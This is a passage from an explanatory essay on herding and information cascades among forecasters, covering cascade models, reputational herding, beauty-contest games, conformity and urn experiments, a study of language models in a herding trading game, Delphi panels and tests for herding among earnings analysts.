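Suppose that 99 of the tips favour B, but the person with the one tip for A chooses first. She goes to A. The second person's tip for B cancels hers, so he relies on the 51 per cent and also goes to A. He would have gone there whatever his tip was, so the third person learns nothing from his choice and is in the same position. All 100 people end up at A, although their tips taken together make it almost certain that B is better.

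An information cascade starts when a person's best choice no longer depends on her own evidence. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, worked out how often cascades lead people to the wrong choice.

Suppose forecasters predict, one after another, whether an invention will arrive by 2050. The odds are even at the start, and each forecaster has private evidence that points the right way 70 per cent of the time. They hear the earlier answers but not the evidence behind them. A forecaster who finds yes and no equally likely follows her own evidence.

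1. The first forecaster follows her evidence and says yes.
2. The second says yes if his evidence agrees. If it doesn't, the two sides balance and he says no. Either way, his answer reveals his evidence.
3. After two yeses, the chance that yes is right is $0.7^2/(0.7^2+0.3^2) = 0.49/0.58$, or 84.5 per cent. If the third forecaster's evidence points to no, the chance falls to 70 per cent, so she still says yes.
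4. The fourth forecaster knows that the third would have said yes in any case. He has learned nothing from her and does the same.

If the first two forecasters disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third is in the same position as the first. In each pair, there is a 49 per cent chance that both are right, a 9 per cent chance that both are wrong, and a 42 per cent chance that they disagree. The probability that a wrong cascade eventually forms is therefore $0.09/0.58$, or about 16 per cent. Cascades usually form quickly, since the chance that ten forecasters avoid one is only $0.42^5$, or 1.3 per cent.

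The chance of a wrong cascade depends heavily on how forecasters break ties. In the 1992 model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people toss a coin when the evidence balances, and the formula then gives a 25 per cent chance of a wrong cascade. Under that rule, the second forecaster's yes is less informative because it may only reflect the coin toss. A slightly overconfident forecaster who always follows her own evidence can help those who come after her, because her choice reveals that evidence.

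The table compares these results with what would happen if the forecasters showed one another their evidence and went with the majority of it.

| Who decides | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| One forecaster alone | 30% |
| Cascade, ties broken by a coin toss | 25% |
| Cascade, ties broken by own evidence | 16% |
| 5 forecasters who pool their evidence | 16% |
| 25 forecasters who pool their evidence | 2% |
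| 101 forecasters who pool their evidence | less than 0.01% |

Forecasters who copy are wrong less often than they would be alone. But a thousand forecasters in a cascade are no more accurate than five who pool their evidence. The forecasters in the model understand this, and after fifty yeses in a row they still put the chance that yes is correct at 84.5 per cent. An outsider who mistook the fifty answers for independent ones would be almost certain of it.

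Cascades also break easily. Suppose someone publishes one new piece of evidence that points to no and is no better than any forecaster's own. The chance of yes drops from 84.5 to 70 per cent. The next forecaster whose private evidence points to no is then at even odds, so she says no, and her answer is informative again. This could explain some of the sudden changes of opinion that Keynes described, although here the change follows at least a little real news.

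Even the possibility that the right answer has changed can lead people to use their own evidence again. *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a later review by Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), gives an example in which the right answer has a 5 per cent chance of changing after 100 people have chosen. The prevailing choice reverses about 9 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as the right answer changes.

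A group can become less accurate when the first person to speak is slightly better informed than the rest. If the first forecaster's evidence is right 71 per cent of the time and everyone else's is right 70 per cent of the time, all the later forecasters defer to her. The group is then wrong 29 per cent of the time instead of 16 per cent. The review mentions that judges in the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which reduces this kind of influence.

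Most forecasters give a number instead of a yes or no, so the cascade model applies less well to them. If the first forecaster says 70 per cent and the second says 50, anyone can work out that the second one's evidence pointed to no. Bikhchandani and colleagues conclude that cascades usually don't occur when people can choose any value on a scale and small differences in evidence change what they choose.

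Rounding can bring cascades back. Suppose that each forecaster's penalty is her squared error, as under Brier's rule, and that she may say only 0, 50 or 100 per cent. If the first forecaster's evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, her expected penalty is 0.3 if she follows it and 0.25 if she says 50. She therefore says 50 whatever her evidence, and so does everybody after her. Adding 25 and 75 per cent to the list solves most of the problem. But when the evidence is right only 51 per cent of the time, forecasters do no better with 49 evenly spaced choices than with three.

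### Why it can be safer to be wrong together

The people in these models only want to be right. In *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) instead studied managers who care about how able they look to future employers. They showed that such managers may copy an earlier manager's investment and ignore good evidence of their own.

In their model, some managers are able and others aren't, and nobody knows which, not even the managers. Able managers see "a piece of the same truth", as *Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) puts it, while the rest see unrelated noise. Some of what happens is unpredictable, so even able managers are sometimes wrong, and when that happens they are wrong together.

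An invented case shows why this favours copying. Suppose that half of all forecasters are able, that all the able ones see the same evidence, and that it is right 70 per cent of the time. The others might as well toss coins. Two forecasters answer the same yes-or-no question, and an employer who takes both answers as honest works out the chance that the second forecaster is able:

| Second forecaster's answer | Proves right | Proves wrong | Result not yet known |
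|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the first | 64% | 53% | 60% |
| Disagrees with the first | 47% | 20% | 33% |

In this model, able forecasters never disagree with each other, so if two forecasters disagree, at least one of them isn't able. The second forecaster therefore does better by agreeing with the first, whatever the outcome. She looks more able if both are wrong than if she alone is right, much as Keynes said that an investor's reputation suffers less from failing conventionally than from succeeding unconventionally.

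An employer who realises that the forecaster would agree in any case will learn nothing from her agreement and will keep the estimate at 50 per cent. The forecaster still has no reason to dissent, because that would lower the estimate to 47 per cent at best.

Whether being wrong together looks better for a forecaster than being right alone depends on how predictable the event is. If able forecasters were right 90 per cent of the time, a second forecaster who was right alone would have a 60 per cent chance of being able, while one who was wrong along with the first would have only a 33 per cent chance. The incentive to copy colleagues is therefore greatest on questions that even able forecasters often get wrong.

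Scharfstein and Stein thought that their result required able people to make the same mistakes. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that it usually doesn't. Suppose that an invention starts with a 55 per cent chance of success and the first manager backs it. The second manager has equally good evidence against it, so the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the chance is still 55 per cent. Backing the invention is therefore more likely to prove right than rejecting it, and managers who prove right look able, so she backs it too. Banerjee's second diner goes to restaurant A for much the same reason.

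If the second manager thinks success is 55 per cent likely and only has to predict success or failure, she gives her honest opinion by predicting success. But suppose she has to decide whether to invest, and success earns the firm 100 while failure costs it 150. The firm should then expect to lose money, but she invests anyway to protect her record. An observer who sees only that the two managers agree can't tell whether the second learned from the first or was protecting her reputation.

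The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* predicts that decision-makers with a high reputation herd less, because they trust their own evidence more and a bad outcome harms them less. It also predicts more herding when experts have highly correlated information.

### Keynes's beauty contest as a game

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, turned Keynes's newspaper competition into a game in which players want to be close both to the truth and to everyone else's answer. All players see the same public estimate, and each also sees a private estimate of her own. Let $a$ be the precision (one divided by the variance of the error) of the public estimate and $b$ that of the private one. The conformity motive $r$ runs from 0, for a player who cares only about accuracy, towards 1, for a player who cares only about matching the others.

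Each player's best answer is $(1-r)$ times her estimate of the truth plus $r$ times her estimate of the average answer. When everybody plays this way, the weight on the public estimate is

$$\frac{a}{a+b(1-r)}.$$

Suppose a public report puts the arrival of an invention at 2040, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2060, and both estimates have a typical error (standard deviation) of 20 years. Their precisions are then equal, so we can set $a=b=1$. If she cares only about accuracy, she gives each estimate a weight of one half and forecasts 2050.

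But suppose that $r$ is 0.5, so she also has to guess what the others will say. She expects their private estimates to centre on 2050, her own best guess at the truth. They have also read the report, so she expects their honest forecasts to average 2045. But they will be guessing about each other too, and each further step of guessing moves the expected average half of the remaining distance to 2040. Taking all the steps together, she gives the public report a weight of $1/(1+0.5)$, or two thirds, and forecasts 2047.

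The forecaster moves towards 2040 because the report is the one thing she knows everyone has read. Her move isn't irrational, and she makes it without having seen anyone else's forecast.

Morris and Shin's best-known result is that a better public estimate can make people less accurate on average, because they were already relying on it too much. This happens only under fairly extreme conditions, when $a/b$ is less than $(2r-1)(1-r)$. That expression is positive only if $r$ is above 0.5, and it never exceeds one eighth, so the public estimate has to be less than an eighth as precise as the private ones.

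These players each give a single date. In *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts*, Satopää, Jia and Keppo let each player give a full probability distribution. The penalty for differing from the others is then how much worse a player's forecast would score if the others' forecasts were right.

The players' distributions are again centred too close together, and they are also too wide. The forecaster in the example centres hers on 2047 with a standard deviation of about 17 years, when her evidence justifies 2050 and 14 years. A narrow distribution would leave little probability for dates her colleagues think likely, and she would face a heavy penalty if they turned out to be right. So if real forecasters agree closely and also give ranges that are too narrow, this model doesn't explain the narrow ranges.

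Satopää and his co-authors also found that better public information no longer did harm, both in the cases they could prove and in their numerical results. They then fitted the model to central-bank surveys of professional forecasters. *Herding in Probabilistic Forecasts* reports that the experts put, on average, around 19 per cent of their effort into making similar forecasts. With an $r$ of 0.19, the forecaster in the example would move only from 2050 to 2049.

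Single-number forecasts alone aren't enough to estimate $r$, however many there are. Forecasters may agree because they want to, or because the public evidence is good and their private evidence is poor. Satopää and colleagues show that for one event, infinitely many combinations of $r$ and the two precisions fit the same set of single numbers. With full distributions, only two combinations fit. In one of their simulations, an $r$ of 0.1 with equally precise public and private evidence produced the same forecasts as an $r$ of 0.31 with private evidence more than three times as precise as public evidence. They would need forecasts of several events to tell these two combinations apart.

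### When it pays to be different

Forecasters sometimes have a reason to disagree. Suppose twenty people have all predicted 2050, and whoever comes closest wins a prize. The next entrant also thinks 2050 is the best single guess, with a standard deviation of 14 years. If she says 2050, she will at best share the prize with the twenty others. If she says 2055, she will win the whole prize if the true date falls after the middle of 2052, which she thinks has about a 43 per cent chance.

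The others can reason in the same way, so they wouldn't all stay at 2050. Ottaviani and Sørensen analysed winner-take-all contests like this one in *The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006). They found anti-herding, in which forecasters exaggerate their differences by giving their private evidence too much weight.

Morris and Shin reach a similar result for a game in which people want to avoid one another's choices, which their formula represents with a negative $r$. The table uses the earlier example, with typical errors of 20 years in both the public and the private estimates, and assumes a very large number of forecasters.

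| Motive | Weight on public estimate | Her forecast | Spread of forecasts | Typical error of one forecaster | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| To differ ($r=-0.5$) | 0.40 | 2052 | 12 years | 14.4 years | 8 years |
| Accuracy only ($r=0$) | 0.50 | 2050 | 10 years | 14.1 years | 10 years |
| To conform ($r=0.5$) | 0.67 | 2047 | 7 years | 14.9 years | 13 years |

Individual forecasters lose little accuracy by conforming to the public report or by exaggerating their differences from it. The accuracy of their average forecast changes much more, because errors in private evidence tend to cancel out in a large group, while everybody shares the error in the public report. Conformity therefore brings the forecasts closer together but makes their average worse, while moderate exaggeration improves the average. Someone who wants a good average should reward forecasters differently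 from someone who wants one good forecaster.

### How much a group's agreement is worth

There is a simple way to measure how much shared error costs. Suppose that $n$ forecasters are equally accurate and that any two of them have errors with correlation $c$. If each one's error has variance $s^2$, the error of their average has variance

$$\frac{s^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)c\bigr).$$

The average of $m$ independent forecasters would have a variance of $s^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters:

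$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}.$$

With a correlation of 0.5, 100 forecasters are equivalent to $100/50.5$, or about two, independent ones. Asking more people hardly helps, since the equivalent number can never exceed $1/c$, where $c$ is the correlation. Even a correlation of 0.1 reduces 100 forecasters to the equivalent of about nine.

Forecasters' errors can be correlated even if nobody copies. In the table above, the errors of forecasters who care only about accuracy have a correlation of 0.5, because they all read the same report and give it half the weight. A hundred of them are equivalent to about two independent forecasters. Adding the conformity motive raises the correlation to 0.8 and lowers the effective number to about 1.2, so most of the loss in this example comes from shared evidence.

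The formula is hard to apply to real forecasts because $c$ is the correlation between errors, and nobody knows the errors until the event happens. Forecasts that look very different can still share an error. Suppose twenty forecasters give dates spread evenly between 2040 and 2080, but all rely on the same mistaken measurement, which makes every date ten years too early. The spread of their dates would not reveal this shared error.

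### Learning, herding and distant events

Banerjee described the diners in his model as showing "herd behavior", but they are only learning as well as they can from what they see. The conformists in Morris and Shin's game do herd, because they would give a different date if they cared only about accuracy.

Asking for forecasts anonymously could help distinguish a cascade from copying to protect a reputation. A forecaster who says yes because two well-informed people said yes should give the same answer anonymously, while one who is protecting her reputation might not. Anonymity would therefore do little about a cascade, and sharing evidence would do little about a forecaster who already ignores good evidence to protect her career.

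Learning from others can still hurt the group, because a forecaster who joins a cascade improves her own answer but reveals nothing about her own evidence to the next person. Banerjee found that people who didn't yet know their place in the queue might all agree to stop the first few from seeing anyone else's choice. Forecasters can do the equivalent by recording everyone's independent impression before they see the other forecasts. They can then change their minds without the group losing their evidence.

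The cascade model fits a forecast for 2080 fairly well in one respect, because nobody in the model finds out whether the earlier people were right, so a delay of decades changes nothing. It fits less well because it assumes that everyone knows how reliable the evidence is and the order in which people spoke. A person who reads ten published forecasts may not know which forecasters had read the others, so she can herd while trying to learn from them.

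How long a group's mistake lasts depends partly on how strong its members' private evidence can be. Bikhchandani and his co-authors explain in their review that a group eventually learns the right answer if a few people may receive almost conclusive evidence, although this can take a very long time. Such evidence may not exist in the early decades of a long forecast.

When the result is decades away, an employer can't yet see who was right, so only the last column of the employer's table applies. The employer then gives a forecaster who agrees a 60 per cent chance of being able, and one who disagrees 33 per cent. But these figures assume that able forecasters all see the same evidence. If their errors were independent, the figures would be about 52 and 48 per cent, and disagreeing would do little harm to a forecaster's reputation. The pressure to conform on a distant question therefore depends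 heavily on whether employers expect able forecasters to reach the same conclusions.

Short careers and short investments can have a similar effect. Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd on the Street* that speculators who must sell soon may all study the same information, even if it is unrelated to an asset's real value, because each profits from knowing what the others know. A consultant who predicts the year 2080 but needs new clients next year is in a comparable position if those clients judge her by what other consultants say.

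A contest for the most accurate forecast is a poor model of a long-run forecaster's situation, since nobody will award the prize during her career. But she may get attention now for predicting an unusual date, and that could push her away from the consensus.

All these models assume that forecasters know the starting odds and how reliable the evidence is, so each can calculate how much weight other people's opinions deserve. Keynes would have questioned this assumption. Under deep uncertainty, forecasters may know neither the odds nor the reliability of the evidence. If a forecaster thinks her own judgement of a distant event is worthless, $b$ is close to zero and, under the formula, she accepts the public estimate almost entirely, even if she has no wish to conform.

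## Experiments on copying and group accuracy

It is hard to tell from real forecasts whether people copy each other too much, because nobody knows what evidence each forecaster had. Experimenters can get around this by handing out the evidence themselves and deciding who sees whose answer. In some experiments participants copied people who knew nothing, and in others they ignored people who were probably right.

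### Agreeing about a light that never moved

In a dark room, a small, still point of light seems to move because the viewer's eyes move. In *A Study of Some Social Factors in Perception*, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif (1935) used this illusion to study how people judge something they cannot measure. He first asked 19 people, one at a time, to estimate how many inches the light had moved, 100 times each. Each person's estimates settled into their own range, with a median of 0.36 inches for one person and 9.62 inches for another.

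He then tested new participants in groups of two or three, who called out their estimates in whatever order they liked. Half the groups had a session alone before three sessions together, while the other half had three sessions together and then one alone. Averaging Sherif's figures for the pairs gives these gaps, in inches, between the two partners' medians:

| Pairs | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Session 4 |
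|---|---|---|---|---|
| Began alone | 4.38 (alone) | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| Began together | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.12 | 0.45 (alone) |

People who began in a group agreed almost at once, and mostly kept to the group's figure when they later judged alone. Only about a quarter of the participants thought the others had influenced them. One group of three followed a single member so closely that Sherif asked about his background, and learned he was president of his college fraternity and manager of the football team.

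Sherif concluded that a group has less influence on people who have first judged alone, and his pairs support this more than his groups of three do. In the pairs' last session together, the gap between members' estimates was 0.54 inches for those who had begun alone and 0.12 for those who had begun together. In the groups of three the gaps were 0.20 and 0.16, so judging alone first had made little lasting difference. Sherif still needed the solo session to know how far apart people had been at the start.

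In experiments published between 1951 and 1956, Solomon Asch gave students a task with an unambiguous answer. Each student had to say which of three lines was the same length as a fourth. The other people in the room worked for Asch, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all gave the same wrong answer aloud before the student's turn. People judging alone made mistakes less than 1 per cent of the time. In the largest series, 123 students gave the majority's answer on 36.8 per cent of the trials where the majority was wrong. About a quarter of the students never went along with it. When one other person in the room answered correctly, errors fell to about a quarter of the rate under a unanimous majority.

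Long-run forecasting resembles Sherif's experiment more than Asch's. Asch's students could see the right answer, so many of those who gave in were hiding what they thought. Sherif's participants could check their estimates only against their own earlier ones and other people's, much like a mining planner who needs a copper price for twenty years ahead. The participants could reasonably suppose that others saw something they didn't. The groups agreed closely on how far the light had moved, although it had not moved at all.

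The comparison with forecasting is inexact because copper will have a price in twenty years, and some of the planner's rivals may know things that help predict it. Sherif showed that people can agree without any of them having evidence, but he did not measure how often forecasters do so.

### Following too little

The cascade models in the previous section assume that people give other people's choices the weight they deserve. Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested this in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). In their experiment, urn A held two balls marked *a* and one marked *b*, while urn B held two marked *b* and one marked *a*. The experimenters chose an urn at random, and six students took turns to draw a ball in private, put it back and announce which urn they thought it came from. A correct answer earned $2.

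As in those models, a student who draws a *b* after the first two students have both announced urn A should normally announce A too. Cascades formed in about 70 per cent of the rounds in which they were possible, and some settled on the wrong urn. When students made mistakes, they tended to rely too much on their own draw.

Later experiments showed the same tendency. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments and used the results to work out when players would have earned more by following the others. This method allows for earlier players' mistakes, which make their choices less informative. When following was the better choice, most players did not do it. The average player contradicted her own evidence only when the odds that it was wrong were higher than 2 to 1, although anything above even odds would have justified it.

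Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) found a flaw in this calculation and published a comment under the same title. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the players' evidence from the draws that happened to come up, although the experimenters had told the players the true figures. In four of the experimental set-ups his method even implied that the first player, who had nobody to follow, should bet against her own evidence. Ziegelmeyer and his co-authors redid the analysis with the true figures, using 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people:

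| | Following others was better | Following own evidence was better |
|---|---|---|
| Players made the better choice | 60% | 92% |
| Share of the best possible earnings they received | 87% | 93% |

Weizsäcker's figure for the top left cell was 44 per cent. On the corrected figures, players began to follow others when the chance that their own evidence was wrong reached about 61 per cent, instead of 68 per cent.

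Players who chose well only 60 per cent of the time could still earn 87 per cent of the maximum because many of their mistakes cost them little. For example, if the majority has a 60 per cent chance of being right, someone who defies it still wins 40 per cent of the time. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues call the players "moderately successful" at learning from others, which seems fair. They also mention an experiment of their own, with almost 20,000 decisions, in which the bias towards one's own evidence had nearly disappeared.

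Players in these experiments copied somewhat too little when they were paid for right answers and gained nothing by agreeing, which is evidence against the view that people simply copy too much. As the cascade models predict, this probably helped later players. But the players knew how reliable everyone's evidence was, which long-run forecasters usually don't.

Incentives also differ outside the laboratory, where an employer may judge forecasters by how closely they match their colleagues. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, created a similar incentive in a version of the experiment that rewarded people for conforming, as Keynes's newspaper contest did, and observed substantial cascades.

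### Language models that ignored the crowd

Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran a herding experiment with 32 finance professionals in London. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), two economists in the US Federal Reserve System, gave the same task to four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro.

Eight traders take turns to buy or sell an asset that is worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time, and sees the earlier trades. In one version, the price adjusts fully to those trades, so it already reflects the information in them, and a trader should always follow her own signal. In the other, the price is set as if there were only a 15 per cent chance that the asset's value had changed, so it moves slowly. After a run of buying, the asset is still cheap, and even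 a trader whose signal points to a value of 0 should buy.

| What traders did | People, full adjustment | Models, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | Models, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed their signal | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Followed one signal, made no trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Did the same thing whatever the signal | 31.3% | 9.5% | 28.5% | 0% |

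Hansen and Lee call following one's signal "rational", which is true in the first version but not always in the second. There, the models never copied the earlier traders, although copying would have been the better choice in about 37 per cent of their decisions. Players in Weizsäcker's data followed the crowd some of the time.

The models' written explanations suggest why. In nearly two thirds of them, the model calculated the asset's value from its own signal alone, ignoring the evidence from earlier trades. In one round of the first version, for example, earlier trades had pushed the price down to 15.52, but a model with a bad signal calculated that the asset was worth 30 and bought it. Combining its signal with the evidence from those trades gives a value of about 7.

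When Hansen and Lee told the models when copying was the best choice, average earnings in the slow version rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. The models then copied in about 47 per cent of decisions, although copying was the best choice in 82 per cent.

Small changes in wording also mattered. When Hansen and Lee relabelled the signals so that red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded the wrong way every time. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not have this problem. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the experiment is weak evidence about current systems. It does show that forecasters who avoid herding can still forecast badly. Avoiding herding also does not make a group of forecasters independent, since eight copies of one model can ignore each other and still make the same mistake.

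### What sharing does to the average

The urn and trading games test whether a person uses other people's opinions well. Someone who wants a good forecast from a panel also needs to know how copying affects the panel's average.

For *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect* (2011), Jan Lorenz and three colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12, six factual questions about Switzerland and paid them for accuracy. The students answered each question five times. Between rounds they saw no answers, the average of their group's answers, or all of their group's answers, depending on the question.

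The students' first guesses could be quite accurate as a group if they were summarised sensibly. When asked how many murders Switzerland had in a particular year, the students gave a median guess of 170, close to the true figure of 198, but a few huge guesses pulled the average up to 838. When students saw each other's answers, their guesses moved closer together without a matching improvement in the group's accuracy, yet the students became more confident. In some cases the range of guesses narrowed until the truth lay near its edge, so the remaining disagreement would have been a misleading measure of the uncertainty.

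The psychologist Simon Farrell pointed out in a reply that individual students had often become more accurate. Both findings can be true, because a student with a wild guess becomes much more accurate by moving towards the others, even if the middle of the group stays where it was.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola got a more favourable result in *Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017). They recruited 1,360 people online and divided them into groups of 40 to estimate things like the number of sweets in a jar. Everyone answered alone and then had two chances to revise. In some groups, each person was connected to the same small number of others and saw their answers. In other groups, everyone saw only the answer of one central person, except that person. In a third set of groups, people saw no one else's answers.

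In the equally connected groups, people's estimates became more alike and the group's estimate also became more accurate. In the centralised groups, the estimate was more likely to get worse. A small invented case shows how this can happen. Three people guess 100, 140 and 180, and the truth is 100:

| What they see and do | Revised guesses | Average |
|---|---|---|
| They see nothing | 100, 140, 180 | 140 |
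| Each sees both others and moves halfway to their average | 130, 140, 150 | 140 |
| The same, but the first person doesn't move | 100, 140, 150 | 130 |
| The first two see only the third, who sees both; all move halfway | 140, 160, 150 | 150 |

If people see each other's guesses and are all equally willing to revise their own, the guesses move closer together but their average stays the same, which is roughly what Lorenz and his colleagues found. The average improves if the more accurate people revise less, and Becker and his colleagues found that they did. If one person is at the centre of the network, the group moves towards that person's answer, whether or not it is accurate.

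This result depends on accurate people having some sense that they are accurate. That is plausible for someone who is good at guessing the number of sweets in a jar, but less obvious for forecasts of the year 2080, where nobody has had any feedback and the people least willing to change their forecasts may be no more accurate than the rest of the group.

In *Harnessing the Wisdom of Crowds* (2020), Zhi Da and Xing Huang studied the question on Estimize, a real forecasting site where amateurs and professionals predict companies' quarterly earnings. They could see how much public information, including other users' forecasts, each user had viewed before making a prediction. Users who viewed more of it made better individual forecasts but gave less weight to their own knowledge, which made the consensus less accurate.

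Users who choose to look at others' forecasts may differ from those who don't, so Da and Huang also ran experiments with Estimize, hiding those forecasts for randomly selected stocks and users. The independent forecasts again produced a more accurate consensus. In November 2015 the site switched to a "blind" system, in which users make their own forecast before they see anyone else's.

This result is compatible with Becker's because people saw others' answers at different stages. Becker's participants all answered independently before seeing anyone else's answer, so the group could use everyone's evidence. On the old Estimize, a user could read the consensus first and submit a number close to it, in which case the group's forecast didn't reflect what she knew about the company.

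### Answering first, sharing afterwards

A possible remedy in the cascade models is to record everyone's independent impression before sharing any answers. Writing an answer down may also make people harder to sway. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard repeated Asch's task in 1955 and had some participants first write their own judgement on a sheet that nobody would collect. These participants gave in to the majority much less often than those who had written nothing.

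The best-known version of this remedy for expert forecasts is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the early 1950s. A typical Delphi study goes as follows:

1. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone.
2. An organiser sends everyone a summary of the answers, and often the reasons for them, without names.
3. The experts revise their answers if they want to, and the organiser repeats the process for one or more rounds.
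4. The organiser reports the median or average of the final answers.

Anonymity removes some of the pressures in the earlier experiments. Nobody has to disagree aloud with a group, as Asch's students did, and nobody knows which answer came from the fraternity president. But if the organiser sends only a median, experts may still move towards it just because it is the median, so it is better to send the arguments as well.

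In 1963, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described an early trial in which seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to reduce American munitions production by a set amount. Their first answers ran from 50 to 5,000, and their final ones from 167 to 360. The trial showed that the method could produce agreement, as Sherif's groups had, but it couldn't show whether the final estimates were more accurate, because the right answer was never known.

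Studies with checkable answers are more encouraging. In a review of the Delphi literature, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate individual answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. These counts don't show how large the differences were, and Delphi procedures varied a good deal between studies.

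Nearly all this evidence comes from questions whose answers the experimenter already knew or would learn within months. The urn players learned the answer at the end of the round, and the Estimize users learned it when the company reported its results. People in these experiments also had some private evidence, such as a ball from the urn or knowledge of a company, which the group could lose if they copied each other. Forecasters of a distant event may all have read the same few reports. If so, answering separately will not remove the errors in those reports.

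Recording the first answers is still worthwhile, because it takes little effort and nobody can reconstruct them later. If a panel forecasting the price of copper in 2046 keeps both its first and its final answers, someone can check in 2046 whether the discussion improved the forecast.

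## Copying in the records of professional forecasters

Researchers who study real forecasters can't control what evidence each one sees, as the urn experimenters did, and usually have only the published forecasts and the eventual outcome. If forty banks all predict growth of about 2 per cent, they may be copying one another or using the same statistics. Economists have tried to separate these explanations using decades of forecasts of company earnings, growth, inflation and exchange rates. They have reached opposite conclusions, partly because their tests measure different things.

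### Comparing disagreement with error

One test divides the forecasters' typical error by the typical disagreement among them. Guedj and Bouchaud (2004), in *Experts' earning forecasts*, applied it to analysts' predictions of annual earnings per share at about 2,800 companies between 1987 and 2004. They expected the two quantities to be of similar size if analysts worked independently, and called the ratio between them the herding ratio:

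| Companies | Error divided by disagreement |
|---|---|
| European Union | about 7 |
| Large US companies (S&P index) | about 10 |
| United Kingdom and Japan | about 20 |
| All US companies in the sample | about 40 |

These figures are rough, since Guedj and Bouchaud put the ratio at 3 to 10 or 5 to 10 elsewhere in the paper, but all their estimates are far above 1.

Guedj and Bouchaud concluded that only copying could explain this. If the analysts had all had good information, they would have agreed and been right. They were badly wrong, so the information must have been ambiguous, and independent analysts would have read it differently.

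This argument is incomplete because events that nobody could have foreseen can also raise the herding ratio. Suppose ten analysts work in separate rooms and all forecast earnings close to 100, differing by about 1. If fires, strikes and lawsuits typically move earnings by about 10, the ratio will be about 10, even though nobody copied anybody. Guedj and Bouchaud found that the analysts they studied also shared a tendency to be too optimistic, but this bias was very small compared with the total error, so it can't explain much of the ratio.

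Forecasters can also make similar predictions without watching each other. In *Anchoring Near the Lighthouse*, Spiwoks, Bizer and Hein (2005) proposed that interest-rate forecasters follow an outside signal that all of them can see. If that signal were the current interest rate, a forecaster who relied too heavily on the present would be hard to distinguish from one who copied her colleagues.

The ratio is still a useful warning to anyone who relies on the forecasts, whatever causes it. Among the large US companies, errors tended to be larger when analysts disagreed more (a correlation of 0.46), but analysts who agreed closely were still often wrong. An investor who took the spread of their forecasts as the margin of error would have been far too confident.

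### The S-statistic

In *Who herds?*, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006) designed a test that a shared surprise would not distort. It checks whether forecasts lie on the wrong side of the outcome more often than they should.

Suppose the published consensus for a company's earnings is 100, but an analyst's own evidence, together with the consensus, points to 110. She thinks the result is as likely to be above 110 as below it, with a standard deviation of 10. She can publish that figure, or move it towards or away from the consensus:

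| Published forecast | Chance that it proves too high |
|---|---|
| 105 (herding) | 31% |
| 110 (honest) | 50% |
| 115 (anti-herding) | 69% |

For an analyst whose evidence points to 90, the same percentages give the chance that her forecast proves too low. The S-statistic averages the two sides:

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{too high, among forecasts above consensus}}{\text{all forecasts above consensus}} + \frac{\text{too low, among forecasts below consensus}}{\text{all forecasts below consensus}}\right)$$

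Honest forecasters should score one half. A lower score points to herding and a higher one to anti-herding.

Averaging the two sides removes the effect of a shared surprise. Suppose an unexpected recession lowers every company's earnings by 10. An honest forecast of 110 then has an 84 per cent chance of being too high, and an honest forecast of 90 has a 16 per cent chance of being too low. The average is still 50 per cent. Optimism that affects all analysts equally cancels out in the same way.

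Bernhardt and colleagues found that analysts anti-herd, issuing forecasts that overshoot the consensus in the direction of their private information. Chen and Jiang, in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, also found that analysts overweighted their private information on average, especially when their forecasts were more favourable than the consensus.

This is compatible with a large herding ratio. Suppose the ten analysts in separate rooms each double their distance from the consensus to attract attention. Their forecasts now differ by about 2, while unforeseen events still move earnings by about 10. The ratio falls only to about 5, so Guedj and Bouchaud's test would still suggest herding, even though all ten are exaggerating their differences.

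Analysts can also stray too far from the consensus without meaning to attract attention. *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* presents evidence that an analyst whose unusual forecast proves wrong becomes more committed to an unusual view of the company. This would look like anti-herding, although the cause might be stubbornness.

### When random error looks like copying

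Researchers can also look for copying by following the same person's forecasts over time. Gallo, Granger and Jeon (2002), in *Copycats and Common Swings*, did this with economic growth forecasts from the Consensus Forecasts survey and found that forecasters moved towards the group's average from the previous period. Gallo and colleagues warned that a group doing this may converge on the wrong value, and that the spread of its forecasts should not be treated as a standard error.

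Clements (2018), in *Do macro-forecasters herd?*, found that forecasters who pay no attention to each other can fail tests of this kind.

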